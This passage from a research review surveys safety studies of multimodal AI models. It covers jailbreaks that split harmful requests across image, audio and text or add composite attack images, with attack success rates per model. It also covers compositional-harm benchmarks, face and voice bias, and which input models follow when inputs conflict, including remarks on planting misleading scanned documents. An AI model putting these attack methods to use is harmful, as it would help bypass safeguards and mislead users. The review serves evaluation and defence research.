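Wang, Li and colleagues describe the drop in refusals as "triggered purely by modality interaction". Their design can't establish this, because every combined request differs from its single-modality versions both in using more than one modality and in being split into pieces.

| | One modality | Two or more modalities |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | Over 90% refused | Not tested |
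| Split request | Not tested | About 75% refused |

These figures are for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The most useful missing test is one that splits a request within text alone. For the knight example, the prompt would ask for a story about the character named in a note, and the note would follow as more text. If the model also refused only 75% of these harmful requests, the split would explain the whole drop. If it still refused over 90%, combining modalities would be a much more likely cause.

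The paper doesn't include this control. Its appendix acknowledges that the splitting "could potentially confuse the model", but argues that the design is still valid because real attackers will split requests. That is a good reason to test split requests, but it doesn't show why they work. The researchers also point out that the refusal signal weakens consistently across different pairs of modalities, and that strengthening it restores refusals. Both results would be expected under either explanation, since every combined request in the experiment was also split. The researchers suggest that future work test versions in which each modality contains the complete request.

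*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the missing comparison. It converts 972 harmful requests into 24 formats and tests 11 omni-models. In formats with two modalities, the text refers to a harmful phrase in an image, video or audio recording. In formats with three, the phrase appears both in an audio recording and in an image or video. The table shows how often models responded with harmful content, as a percentage of the inputs they understood. The averages in the last row are calculated from the results for individual models.

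| Model | One modality | Two modalities | Three modalities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| Average of all 11 models | 16.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 |

All 11 models produced harmful content more often with three modalities than with one. On average, the rate rose by 14 points from one modality to two, when the phrase moves out of the instruction, and by about 6 more when a third modality added a second copy of the phrase. This fits the view that separating the phrase from the instruction contributes a large part of the effect, but the formats also differ in other ways. For example, some combined formats include AI-generated pictures, while the image-only format shows text.

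Combining inputs did not consistently weaken refusal. When the second copy appeared, 7 of the 11 models refused more often, although 10 of the 11 also produced harmful content more often. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate rose from 57.4% to 63.5%, while its rate of harmful content rose from 19.8% to 27.5%. Both rates could rise because fewer answers were neither refusals nor harmful. One possible reason is that a repeated phrase is easier to understand, which helps a model both recognise a request as harmful and fulfil it.

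### What the accompanying image contributes

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the mere presence of a second modality weakens refusal by attaching a harmless image to harmful requests. It used 313 requests and five models, and based the success rate on how specific and convincing each answer was. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1.3% of the requests alone, to none when a benign, unrelated image accompanied them, and to 28.4% with a composite image from a known attack. The pattern was similar on the other models, with one exception on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

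The content of the image therefore matters more than its presence. However, three of the attack image's twelve tiles contain parts of the request as text, so the image provides more than context. The control also has no condition with the attack image alone, so the interaction can't be calculated from it.

The models also had different weaknesses. An attack that disguises written instructions by mirroring them succeeded 81% of the time against GPT-4o but 2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The composite attack succeeded at similar rates against both, 28% and 32%.

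Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tested which properties of an image mattered by changing the picture while keeping the harmful instruction identical. They attributed a difference to one property only if no other property they measured had changed. One result met this standard. The nine tiles without request text showed generated scenes related to the request, and replacing them with scenes generated for other requests lowered the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 12 percentage points.

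In 84% of cases, the replacement scene came from a different category of harm, so the change of topic might have distracted the model. When the researchers swapped scenes only within the same category, they still found a drop from 23.2% to 14.3%.

This result applies to one model. None of the other four showed a statistically significant effect, although the attack already succeeded so often on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking that related scenes had little room to raise the rate. On a second set of requests, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 6 points, but 119 requests were too few to confirm the effect. Judges also disagreed by about 10 points, nearly as much as the effect. It is also unclear whether related scenes make the model more willing to comply or unrelated harmful scenes make it more cautious, because the study didn't include the harmless generated scenes that could distinguish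 the two.

Other changes had effects that the researchers couldn't assign to one property:

- *Number of different pictures.* Increasing the distinct distractor pictures from one to nine had no detectable effect on Gemma-3-4B or Qwen3-VL-8B. Earlier versions of the test had seemed to show a large effect, but in those versions the written part of the request was not always visible.
- *Borders and padding.* Two renderings of nearly the same composite had success rates of 60% and 41% on Gemma-3-4B. The difference was larger than the effect of related scenes, although neither layout was meant to carry any meaning.
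- *Source of the tiles.* On the same model, filling the distractor tiles with noise gave 73%, generated related scenes 66% and natural photographs 41%. The amount of detail in the image and its similarity to the request also changed, so the source of the tiles may not be the reason.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested relevance on a wider range of models in *MMJailBench*. They crossed 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of relevant image and two ways of delivering the instruction, as ordinary text or as text inside an image. Every possible combination gave 16,320 inputs for each of 16 models. This factorial design makes it possible to estimate each factor's effect while the others vary and to check whether the factors interact.

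Wording affected compliance most. Relevant images also systematically increased it, especially identity credentials and authorisation documents, which make a request look legitimate. Moving the instruction from text into an image did not consistently increase compliance. This agrees with AdvBench-Omni, where models usually still refused when the complete request was inside an image.

The average attack success rate ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its score may be too low, but the models differ so much that any single figure for the risk of combined inputs would be misleading.

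### Harm that exists only in the combination

In AdvBench-Omni, GPT-5's instructions required only the written part to look harmless, and the other input contained the harmful content. In compositional harm, by contrast, each input is harmless alone. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark. In its opening example, a photo of the ground, taken from a rooftop, is paired with a request for the model to encourage exploring new worlds. Together they suggest that the user may be considering suicide, so a cheerful answer could be dangerous.

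The user here may be in distress rather than attacking the model, and the image contains no hidden forbidden instruction. To answer safely, the model must connect the photo with the text, use knowledge of what the situation could mean, and predict the effect of its reply. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* calls these abilities integration, knowledge and reasoning.

The benchmark contains 167 cases written by people and 102 made with AI assistance, across nine areas such as self-harm, illegal activities and privacy. Suitable cases were hard to generate. GPT-4o produced 1,019 questions from 2,000 images, and 964 passed a safety check on the text alone, but human reviewers kept only 102. The researchers also ran the benchmark through two commercial safety filters, which rated about 95% and 96% of the entries as safe.

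People then judged the responses of 15 models to the 167 human-written cases. Thirteen models answered safely less than half the time, and the best, GPT-4V, did so about 53% of the time. These models were all available by 2024, so the results don't show how often current models fail. Researchers still use the benchmark, including in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, from September 2026.

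These cases are built so that neither input is harmful alone and the harm comes from the combination, so separate safety checks on each input can miss it. But a model may fail them for reasons other than difficulty in combining modalities. It might give the same unsafe answer if the user described the rooftop in words, because it lacks the relevant knowledge or doesn't think through the consequences. Testing a written version of each scene would help to separate these explanations, just as a text-only split would for AdvBench-Omni.

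Inputs from a single modality can also be harmful in combination. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) studies sets of images that are harmless individually but imply something harmful when viewed together. Its specially trained detector, MiShield, classified 91.11% of the sets correctly. Some of its errors came from inferring danger from details that were only suspicious.

Measuring that kind of error requires harmless combinations as well as harmful ones. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) introduces MuPHI, a benchmark that pairs harmful combinations of images and captions with harmless counterparts and records why each harmful one is harmful. A model can't do well on it just by treating every rooftop photo as a sign of harm. Training detectors on labels alone improved their performance on familiar data, but the improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of harm.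 This suggests that the detectors had partly learned patterns specific to one dataset instead of how two harmless inputs become harmful together.

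## How do social biases change when a model sees or hears a person?

A photo or a recording often reveals a person's apparent gender, ethnicity, age or accent, which a typed request may leave out. A joint model can use that information even when it is irrelevant to the task.

The cleanest way to test whether a person's face or voice biases a model is to keep the words the same and change only the face or voice. Any difference in the response must then come from the speaker's apparent identity. Linguists call this a matched-guise test and have long used it on human listeners. Researchers also compare a model's response to a picture of a person with its response to a written description, but this evidence is weaker because a picture and a description never contain exactly the same information.

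### The same recording with different faces

In *You Have a Face for Radio*, Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) applied the matched-guise test to speech transcription. They took 150 English recordings, 50 each in Indian, US and UK accents, and photographs of 500 people, balanced across five ethnic groups and two genders. They then used a lip-sync program to animate every face to every recording, which produced 75,000 videos.

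They tested mWhisper-Flamingo, a specialised speech recogniser that also reads lips from a greyscale crop of the mouth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general omni-model. The error rate is the number of words a system replaces, omits or adds per 100 words in the correct transcript. The table shows the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups of faces with the highest and lowest rates. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

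| System and accent | Quiet recording | With background voices |
|---|---:|---:|
| mWhisper-Flamingo, Indian | 4.05* | 1.71 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo, US | 0.98 | 3.95* |
| mWhisper-Flamingo, UK | 2.27* | 2.84* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Indian | 1.19* | 2.73* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, US | 0.26 | 0.95* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, UK | 0.90 | 1.62* |

mWhisper-Flamingo's error rate on the same recordings differed most between Asian men's faces (about 23%) and Indian men's faces (about 27%), a difference of roughly one error in every 25 words. Gemini's largest difference was 2.73 percentage points.

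This is a true cross-modal bias, because adding video creates the disparity. Both systems can also transcribe the audio alone, which removes the difference between faces because there is no face to affect the transcript. Error rates can still differ between accents. Without video, mWhisper-Flamingo's error rate was 21.5% on Indian-accented recordings and 12.9% on US-accented ones, but these were different sentences recorded in different conditions, so accent may not explain the whole gap.

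Adding video also made transcription of the quiet recordings less accurate on average. It helped in some noisy conditions, cutting Gemini's error rate by nearly 4 points for both Indian and US accents. However, error rates differed significantly between faces for all three accents in noise, but for only one in quiet, probably because the model relies more on the face when the sound is poor. The people who gain most from video may therefore also be the most affected by this bias.

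It is less clear which groups' speech would be transcribed worst in real life. When Nachesa and colleagues replaced the lip-synced videos with still photographs, mWhisper-Flamingo still treated faces differently, which they take as evidence that lip-sync didn't cause the bias. But on the quiet Indian-accented recordings, Indian faces had the highest average error rate of any ethnic group with lip-sync and the lowest with still photographs. The lip-sync program may animate some faces less accurately than others, which would lead a lip-reading system to make more mistakes on them. The experiment gives strong evidence that a face can change a transcript, but weaker evidence about how large the effect would be for real speakers.

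### A student in a picture and in words

In *Edu-MMBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge students differently by race, gender, socioeconomic status, health and hobbies. They used DALL-E 3 to generate pictures of fictional students, then compared GPT-4o's responses to the pictures with its responses to written descriptions.

One measure adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people tend to sort items faster when a pairing fits their existing associations. A model's reaction time means little, so the researchers used its self-reported confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared pairings that fit a typical association with pairings that go against it:

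$$\text{CBI} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{typical}} - A_{\text{reversed}}}{200}$$

Each $A$ is the model's average confidence over pairings of that kind, with confidence counted as 0 when the answer doesn't match the pairing. A neutral model scores 0.5 on the index, while a model that averaged 70 for the typical pairings and 40 for the reversed ones would score 0.65.

The other measure is based on decisions in which the model chooses between two equally qualified students, for example for a recommendation. A choice the researchers define as biased scores 1, the opposite choice scores 0 and a refusal scores 0.5. The index is the average of these scores, with less weight on answers the software couldn't interpret.

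The table shows how far each index was from 0.5, in either direction. With images, the bias was statistically significant for the first three attributes but not for gender or hobbies. With text, it was not significant for any of the five.

| Attribute | Association, text | Association, image | Decision, text | Decision, image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
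| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Hobby | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

For race, a decision score of 0.187 means that GPT-4o favoured one side about 69% of the time, assuming it never refused. With written descriptions, it did so about 51% of the time.

The table doesn't show the direction of the bias, so more bias doesn't necessarily mean more hostility towards disadvantaged students. Most of the ten models in the wider study favoured students from lower socioeconomic backgrounds when making decisions. Refusals also affect the decision score. If written descriptions made GPT-4o refuse more often, its score would move towards neutral even if the choices it did make were just as biased.

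Li and colleagues conclude that images bypass safeguards that work on text. Another possible explanation is that a written description states a student's race outright, which may make the model respond more cautiously, while a picture leaves race implicit. The comparison therefore changes both the modality and how explicit the information is, much as AdvBench-Omni changed both the number of modalities and whether a request was split. A written description that only hinted at race, perhaps through a name, would help separate the two effects.

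The image generator could also add unintended differences, such as in clothing or expression. Reviewers rejected about 10% of the pictures, some of them for stereotyped content, but subtler patterns could remain. GPT-4o is also an older model, and the newer GPT-5.2 showed no statistically significant bias in its associations when tested on pictures. The researchers warn, however, that models with neutral associations could still make biased decisions.

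### Does the bias come from the image or the text?

Causal mediation analysis tries to trace a bias through a model. Researchers change part of an input, such as a person's gender, and measure how much of the resulting change in output passes through a particular component.

An early example, *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024), studied GLIP, a model that detects objects in pictures. The paper measured how much more often GLIP wrongly reported each object in photos of one gender than the other, then added up the differences. If GLIP wrongly saw a handbag in 6% of photos of women and 2% of photos of men, the handbag would add 0.04. The total was 1.434 on MSCOCO, a standard set of photos. Some of this was chance, since random splits of photos of the same gender gave about 0.3.

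Masking the people in the images reduced total bias by 32.57%, while replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15.48%. On a second dataset the reductions were 12.98% and 5.64%. Weng and colleagues conclude that images contributed more than twice as much bias as text. However, masking a person also removes clothing, posture and anything else inside the outline, while the text edit changes one word. Part of the difference could come from masking being the larger edit.

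Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, retrained one encoder at a time on examples that contradict gender stereotypes. In photos of two people, CLIP's reported gender gap in accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.17 when they retrained only the text encoder, and to 0.08 when they retrained only the image encoder. In PaliGemma2, they found that the text side was more biased, so the main source of bias depends on the model.

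It can also depend on the question. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked models whether a photo showed, for example, a male nurse, then swapped the gender in the question. They ran the swapped question again while partly restoring one layer's activations from the original question. In their notation, the effect through that layer is

$$\text{AIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))\big]$$

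where $Y$ is the model's tendency to answer "yes", the first 1 stands for the swapped question, and $M(1)$ and $M(0)$ are the layer's states under the swapped and original questions.

Language layers usually had the largest effects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the total effect on one dataset, compared with about 35% for individual vision layers. The researchers changed gender in the text, which may favour language layers. When they left the occupation out of the question they gave InstructBLIP, vision layers had the largest effects. It is unclear why the vision layers in LLaVA had any effect, because its image encoder normally processes the picture without the question as input.

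These percentages can't be read as separate shares of the bias, because in the larger LLaVA-1.5 model one language layer scored 111% and individual vision layers scored about 78%. The percentages also don't reliably show where to intervene. When Zhao and colleagues weakened six layers in turn, the correlation between a layer's measured effect and the reduction in bias was only 0.33. They caution that the method shows where replacing activations changes the output, not how the bias arises.

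Images can also correct a bias that comes from text. In *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), strengthening the image's influence on the answer made models less likely to assume, for example, that a guard is a man. On MSCOCO, LLaVA's score rose from 0.67 to nearly 1, where 1 means no measured gender bias. The score excludes descriptions that don't mention gender, and the method made one of the other models slightly worse on one dataset. The result still fits with *Edu-MMBias*, because paying attention to a person's appearance helps when the task is to describe them but can create bias when appearance should be irrelevant.

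### What a voice adds to the words

In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight audio models with 1,370 recordings. They matched male and female speakers for words, accent, age range and recording length. The models chose which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", better described the speaker.

The researchers summarised the choices as a log odds ratio:

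$$\text{LOR} = \ln \frac{N_{m,M} \, N_{f,F}}{N_{f,M} \, N_{m,F}}$$

Here $N_{m,M}$ counts how often male speakers received the stereotypically male term, $N_{f,M}$ counts how often female speakers received it, and so on. A score of zero means no association between the speaker's gender and the term chosen. For occupations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63, the score a model would get if it chose the male term for 58% of men and 42% of women. Three of the eight models, including Llama-Omni, showed no significant bias.

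Gemini's score fell to 0.23 when it was given the same words as text, with a typically male or female name in front, which would correspond to 53% of men and 47% of women. Across the models, voice raised the ratio by an average of 0.11 for occupations and 0.14 for adjectives, although GPT-4o Audio was an exception. Voice may have a larger effect partly because twelve seconds of speech signals gender more strongly than a single name.

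Pitch appears to be part of the cause. In the adjective test, the researchers lowered the pitch of the highest-pitched recordings to match the lowest-pitched ones, leaving the words unchanged. Gemini then chose stereotypically female terms 47.1% of the time, almost the same as the 46.6% for naturally low voices.

Models that identified a speaker's gender more accurately also tended to stereotype more. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it correctly for 99% of speakers and had the strongest bias, while Llama-Omni did so for only 36%. *Speak Your Mind* (2025) found a similar pattern in four models that continue a spoken passage. The speaker's gender consistently affected the wording of the continuation only in the model that could reproduce the speaker's voice reasonably well. A model has to detect a difference between voices before it can respond to it, but more capable models may also differ in other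 relevant ways.

What a person says can matter more than how they sound. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) separated the two in five speech-to-speech systems and found that the bias was in the words, not in the sound of the replies. When a male voice read stereotypically feminine material in Chinese, GLM-4-Voice judged the speaker to be female half the time. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Holtermann and colleagues used everyday speech and kept the words identical across genders. Voice can influence a model when the words are neutral, but strongly stereotyped words can override its influence.

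Some of this bias comes from the underlying language model. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) found that Qwen2-Audio largely inherited the biases of its language model, whereas LLaMA-Omni was less biased than its language model in 7 of 11 categories. Removing the voice would not remove inherited biases.

A speaker's accent also affects a model's answers. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to deliver the same words in six English accents and two gender presentations. Across 2,880 interactions with three speech models, speakers with Eastern European accents received less helpful answers, especially when the voice sounded female. The answers remained polite, so a test for rude or offensive language would have missed the difference. Human raters were more sensitive to it than language-model judges, which suggests that automated tests can understate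 this kind of bias.

The effect also appears with real recordings, not only with cloned voices, which may contain artefacts. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much accent shifted the answers of eight models across five open-ended tasks. The choice of model made a large difference. Scores, where lower means less bias, ranged from 5.05 to 27.44 for DeSTA, an audio model, and from 1.94 to 4.04 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

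### Lower accuracy is not always unequal treatment

Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, measured bias in four omni-models as differences in accuracy between groups. The study compared image, video and audio tasks and found the largest differences in audio.

The table compares faces and voices from the same dataset, with 120 samples per group. The age columns show the standard deviation of accuracy across four age groups, and the gender columns show the difference in accuracy between men and women. All figures are in percentage points.

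| Model | Age, image | Age, audio | Gender, image | Gender, audio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 39.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3n | 28.4 | 20.5 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 27.8 | 38.2 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 17.8 | 28.5 | 12.5 | 93.3 |

Audio differences were larger in six of the eight comparisons. The age figures slightly exaggerate the contrast because the image and audio columns appear to use different versions of the standard deviation. With the version used for images, Gemini's audio figure would be 34.6, still much higher than 19.1.

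Image tasks were not always fairer. For skin tone, the standard deviation across groups in the same dataset ranged from 14.3 points for Gemini to 50.0 for Qwen. Video tasks had the smallest differences, at no more than 7.5 points, but they had only 20 samples per group, and the questions were about what a person was doing or how much of the body was visible. The differences may therefore be small because the questions were easier or more neutral, not because video has an advantage.

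Many of the largest gaps between groups came from models failing at the task by giving almost everyone the same answer. Qwen assigned 99.8% of faces to the third of six skin-tone categories. Answers one category away counted as correct, so Qwen was 100% accurate for categories 2 to 4 and 0% accurate for the others. Phi classified nearly 92% of voices as female, so it was right for 95% of women and 1.7% of men. Failures to answer, which occurred only in audio, also counted as errors.

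A model can also look fair because it is wrong about nearly everyone. One of the retrained versions of CLIP that Kavuri and colleagues tested had a gender gap of only 0.08, but it was correct for just 10% of men and 2% of women.

Whether an accuracy gap is harmful depends on what the model is used for. In transcription, it gives some people worse service. On short recordings, Gemini's word accuracy was about 85% in Spanish but 36% in Telugu. In guessing gender, however, poor accuracy may accompany less stereotyping, as it did for Llama-Omni. The Elobaid and Holtermann papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

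Although omni-models accept several modalities, these tests mostly present a person through one at a time. The lip-sync experiment comes closest to testing a combination, since it pairs every face with every accent. On quiet recordings, the face changed mWhisper-Flamingo's results by up to 4.05 points for Indian accents but only 0.98 for US accents, which hints that face and accent interact. A fuller test would independently vary the face, the voice and what the person says. It could show whether a face and a voice that both trigger a stereotype cause a much greater disadvantage together than either does alone.

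## Which input does a model believe when its inputs disagree?

Suppose a photo shows a dog, a recording contains a cat's miaow, and a line of text mentions a sheep. A model asked which animal is present can follow one input, mix them, or point out that they disagree. Researchers call this a conflict test. The share of answers that follow each input over many such tests measures the model's modality preference.

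An attacker who can corrupt only one input would want to corrupt the one that most affects the model's answer. When inputs disagree, current omni-models mostly follow the image, but this depends heavily on how a test presents the evidence.

### Showing and stating

Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tri-PvP* that earlier conflict tests did not separate an input's modality from whether it shows something or only states it. A photo shows a dog, whereas text can only state that there is one. A model that follows photos over text might therefore be favouring direct evidence over statements, whatever the modality.

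To separate the two, the researchers used two kinds of image and two kinds of audio. The image was either a photo or a picture of a written sentence, such as "A cat is involved here". The audio was either a real sound or a synthetic voice reading a similar sentence. The researchers created 500 sets of three conflicting labels for each of four subjects (animals, emotions, environments and music) and presented every set in all four combinations of image and audio, making 8,000 samples.

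The questions were open-ended and avoided words such as "see" and "hear", which might favour one input. Nothing in the samples made one input more reliable than another, so Piao and colleagues treat acknowledging the conflict as the appropriate response. A judge model sorted the answers, and the researchers agreed with it on 97.1% of the 800 they checked.

The models tested were Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemini 3 Flash. Following the image was the most common outcome in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and condition, often in more than 60% of answers. Audio was the least followed input in 18 of the 20, usually in less than 10% of answers.

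The form of the evidence still made a large difference. With a spoken statement as the audio, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the image 49.7% of the time when it was a photo, but only 12.7% when it showed a written sentence. With the written sentence, 60.1% of the model's responses acknowledged the conflict, listed all three inputs or declined to answer, rather than following another input.

Spoken statements had more influence than real sounds. When the image was a photo, Gemma 4 followed the audio 0.9% of the time if the audio was a real sound and 25.4% of the time if it was a spoken sentence. Piao and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this comes from how developers train the encoders. Vision encoders generally learn to represent what a picture shows, while many audio encoders start from speech recognition, which rewards recovering words.

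### The order of the inputs

The main experiment always presented the image first, then the audio, the text and the question. Piao and colleagues also ran two of the models with the three inputs in every possible order. The table shows the percentage of the time each model followed the input in each position when all three inputs were statements.

| Model and input | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
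| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, image | 12.2 | 15.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 4.5 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, text | 3.4 | 4.7 | 20.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, image | 75.9 | 17.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, audio | 24.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, text | 45.4 | 6.3 | 22.3 |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed each input most often when it came last, just before the question, while Gemma 4 did so when it came first. Moving the audio ahead of the image cut the share of Gemma's answers that followed the image from 74.9% to 17.8%. The share that followed the text rose from 5.1% to 39.6%, although the text stayed third.

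Piao and colleagues conclude that their main findings hold when the input order changes, because the image has the most influence in most conditions when they average over all six orders. But an application that always uses one order is subject to the model's preference under that order, which can differ greatly from the average.

### Why do other studies find that text wins?

In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave seven audio-language models recordings paired with written descriptions that were accurate, irrelevant or false. On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen-Audio-Chat was right 87.8% of the time with the recording alone and 87.9% with an irrelevant description, but only 1.7% with a false one. The model could evidently use the recording, but it almost always followed the text when the two conflicted. Even the accuracy of the most resistant model,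 Audio-Flamingo2, fell from 68.0% to 35.3%.

These results are compatible with a preference for images, because the models had no image to follow. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, tested ten omni-models on pairs of conflicting inputs. Every model followed images more than text or audio, and text more than audio. When all three inputs conflicted, eight of the ten chose the image more than half the time, while Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 chose the text 52% of the time. Every model chose the audio less than 21% of the time.

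The design of the audio test may also have strengthened the preference for text. The prompt described the text as "derived from audio content", though with a warning that it might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote the false descriptions to contradict the recording directly, so the tested model could take a wrong answer straight from the text but had to work out the correct one from the sound.

Poor audio recognition explains some of the results too. The seven models scored only 24.5% to 49.9% at recognising emotions in speech without any text. If a model usually gets a speaker's emotion wrong, relying on a description makes some sense. Poor recognition can't explain the collapse on everyday sounds, though, because Qwen-Audio-Chat usually identified those correctly.

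Audio isn't always the input a model is least likely to follow. In *Compose and Fuse* (2025), each input gave a complete line of reasoning that led to a different answer. A Qwen model chose the audio answer 44.6% of the time and the visual answer 17.2%, while Baichuan chose the visual answer 49.0% of the time. The models often chose the answer from a modality other than the one they handled best alone.

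Studies of images and text contradict *Tri-PvP* more directly. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models usually followed relevant but contradictory text over an image, and that open models did so more than proprietary ones. The results may differ because *Tri-PvP* tested newer models, but image quality also matters. In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), weakening the image made Qwen3 shift sharply towards the contradictory text.

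*When Modalities Conflict* (2025) could explain many of these results. It attributes a model's choice to how uncertain the model is about each input alone and which input it favours when it is equally uncertain about both. The same model could therefore favour the image in a test with clear photos and the other input in a test with difficult ones.

### The same words as text and as an image

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed the difference in content by presenting the same passage either as ordinary text or as an image of that text. They tested 13 models on passages that contradicted what each model had answered from memory. If $F_{\text{image}}$ and $F_{\text{text}}$ are the shares of cases in which a model consistently follows each version, the normalised gap is

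$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{image}} - F_{\text{text}}}{F_{\text{image}} + F_{\text{text}}}$$

A positive score means a preference for the image. The researchers also presented two conflicting passages together, one in each form, and reversed their order. The table shows results for six of the models on one dataset, ConflictQA.

| Model | One passage | Image, then text | Text, then image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
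| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.86 | 79.41 | 84.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.29 | 1.80 | 63.37 |
| GPT-4o | 9.75 | 4.40 | −19.05 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.64 | −38.24 | 79.25 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.27 | −93.03 | 58.77 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −9.17 | −95.45 | −94.86 |

Eight of the 13 models changed which form they preferred when the order was reversed. Seven of those eight favoured whichever passage came last, while GPT-4o favoured the first. On a second dataset, where the conflicting passages differed only in the answer, six models switched and the gaps were generally smaller.

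Even the way a model prepares an image can change the result. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the image processing that LLaVA uses, its score on the second dataset moved from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's −34.92. This may be because LLaVA's processing makes small print harder to read. Giving LLaVA the processing that Qwen2.5-VL uses barely affected it, so image processing can't be the only cause of the difference between the two models.

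Lee and colleagues conclude that modality preference is an artefact of the test and not a fixed property of a model, but this seems too strong for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 favoured images in all six combinations of dataset and presentation, and both LLaVA models favoured text in all six. For most of the others, a single preference score is hard to interpret without knowing the order of the inputs and the material used.

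Instructions don't reliably correct the imbalance. Telling models to consider both sources jointly made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more balanced but raised GPT-5.4's image-first score from 1.80 to 71.26.

### Where the preference appears inside a model

Yan and colleagues and Piao and colleagues each trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict from a model's hidden states which input its answer will follow. They reached different conclusions about the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The accuracy of Yan and colleagues' probe rose from about 50% to 90% between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers, whereas that of Piao and colleagues' probe approached its final level within the first few layers.

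The results may differ because Yan and colleagues asked the same question every time, while Piao and colleagues used different questions for animals, emotions and the other subjects. If the model's preference varied by subject, a probe on an early layer could predict it partly by recognising the question. Neither result shows that the layers where a probe succeeds cause the preference.

The probe can still help detect errors. Yan and colleagues used it to find answers that reported something absent from the relevant input, such as an object that wasn't in the picture. Across three models and four tests, the probe gave a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer 72% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

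High attention to an input does not necessarily mean that a model relies on it. In *C3PO*, Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) found that some models directed about 90% of their attention to text, although the text consisted mainly of the question. They attributed 86% to 95% of ten models' failures to relying on one modality and ignoring others, but the modality the models relied on varied by task.

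### Does the preferred input make the best target?

Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers could put harmful content in the modality a model trusts most, but they didn't test this. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' single passages, which resemble a false document planted among a model's sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 42.86 means it followed a contradictory passage 2.5 times as often when the passage was an image. An attacker trying to mislead it would therefore do better with a scanned page than with plain text. On the same dataset, 11 of the 13 models had gaps of less than 10, so the choice between text and image would matter much less for them.

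This test only partly simulates an attack, because some of the passages corrected a model's mistaken memory. A real attacker may also face two honest inputs that agree, whereas in *Tri-PvP* all three disagree. Mukherjee and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni resolved 36.74% of conflicts in tasks with video and audio, but 77.76% in tasks that added a still image. They suggest that the image can act as a tie-breaker. However, one of the tasks with an image also included a disclaimer about the misleading evidence, so the image may not account for the whole difference.

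For jailbreaks, the link between a model's preferred input and its vulnerability looks weaker. Lee and colleagues took harmful requests from an existing benchmark and moved each whole request into an image. This raised the success rate by an average of 6.99 percentage points across three models, 13 kinds of harm and four versions of the original attack. The increase was 9.30 points for LLaVA, which strongly favours text when its inputs conflict, and 3.74 for Qwen. If attacks worked best through the preferred input, LLaVA should have been among the models least affected by the move to images.

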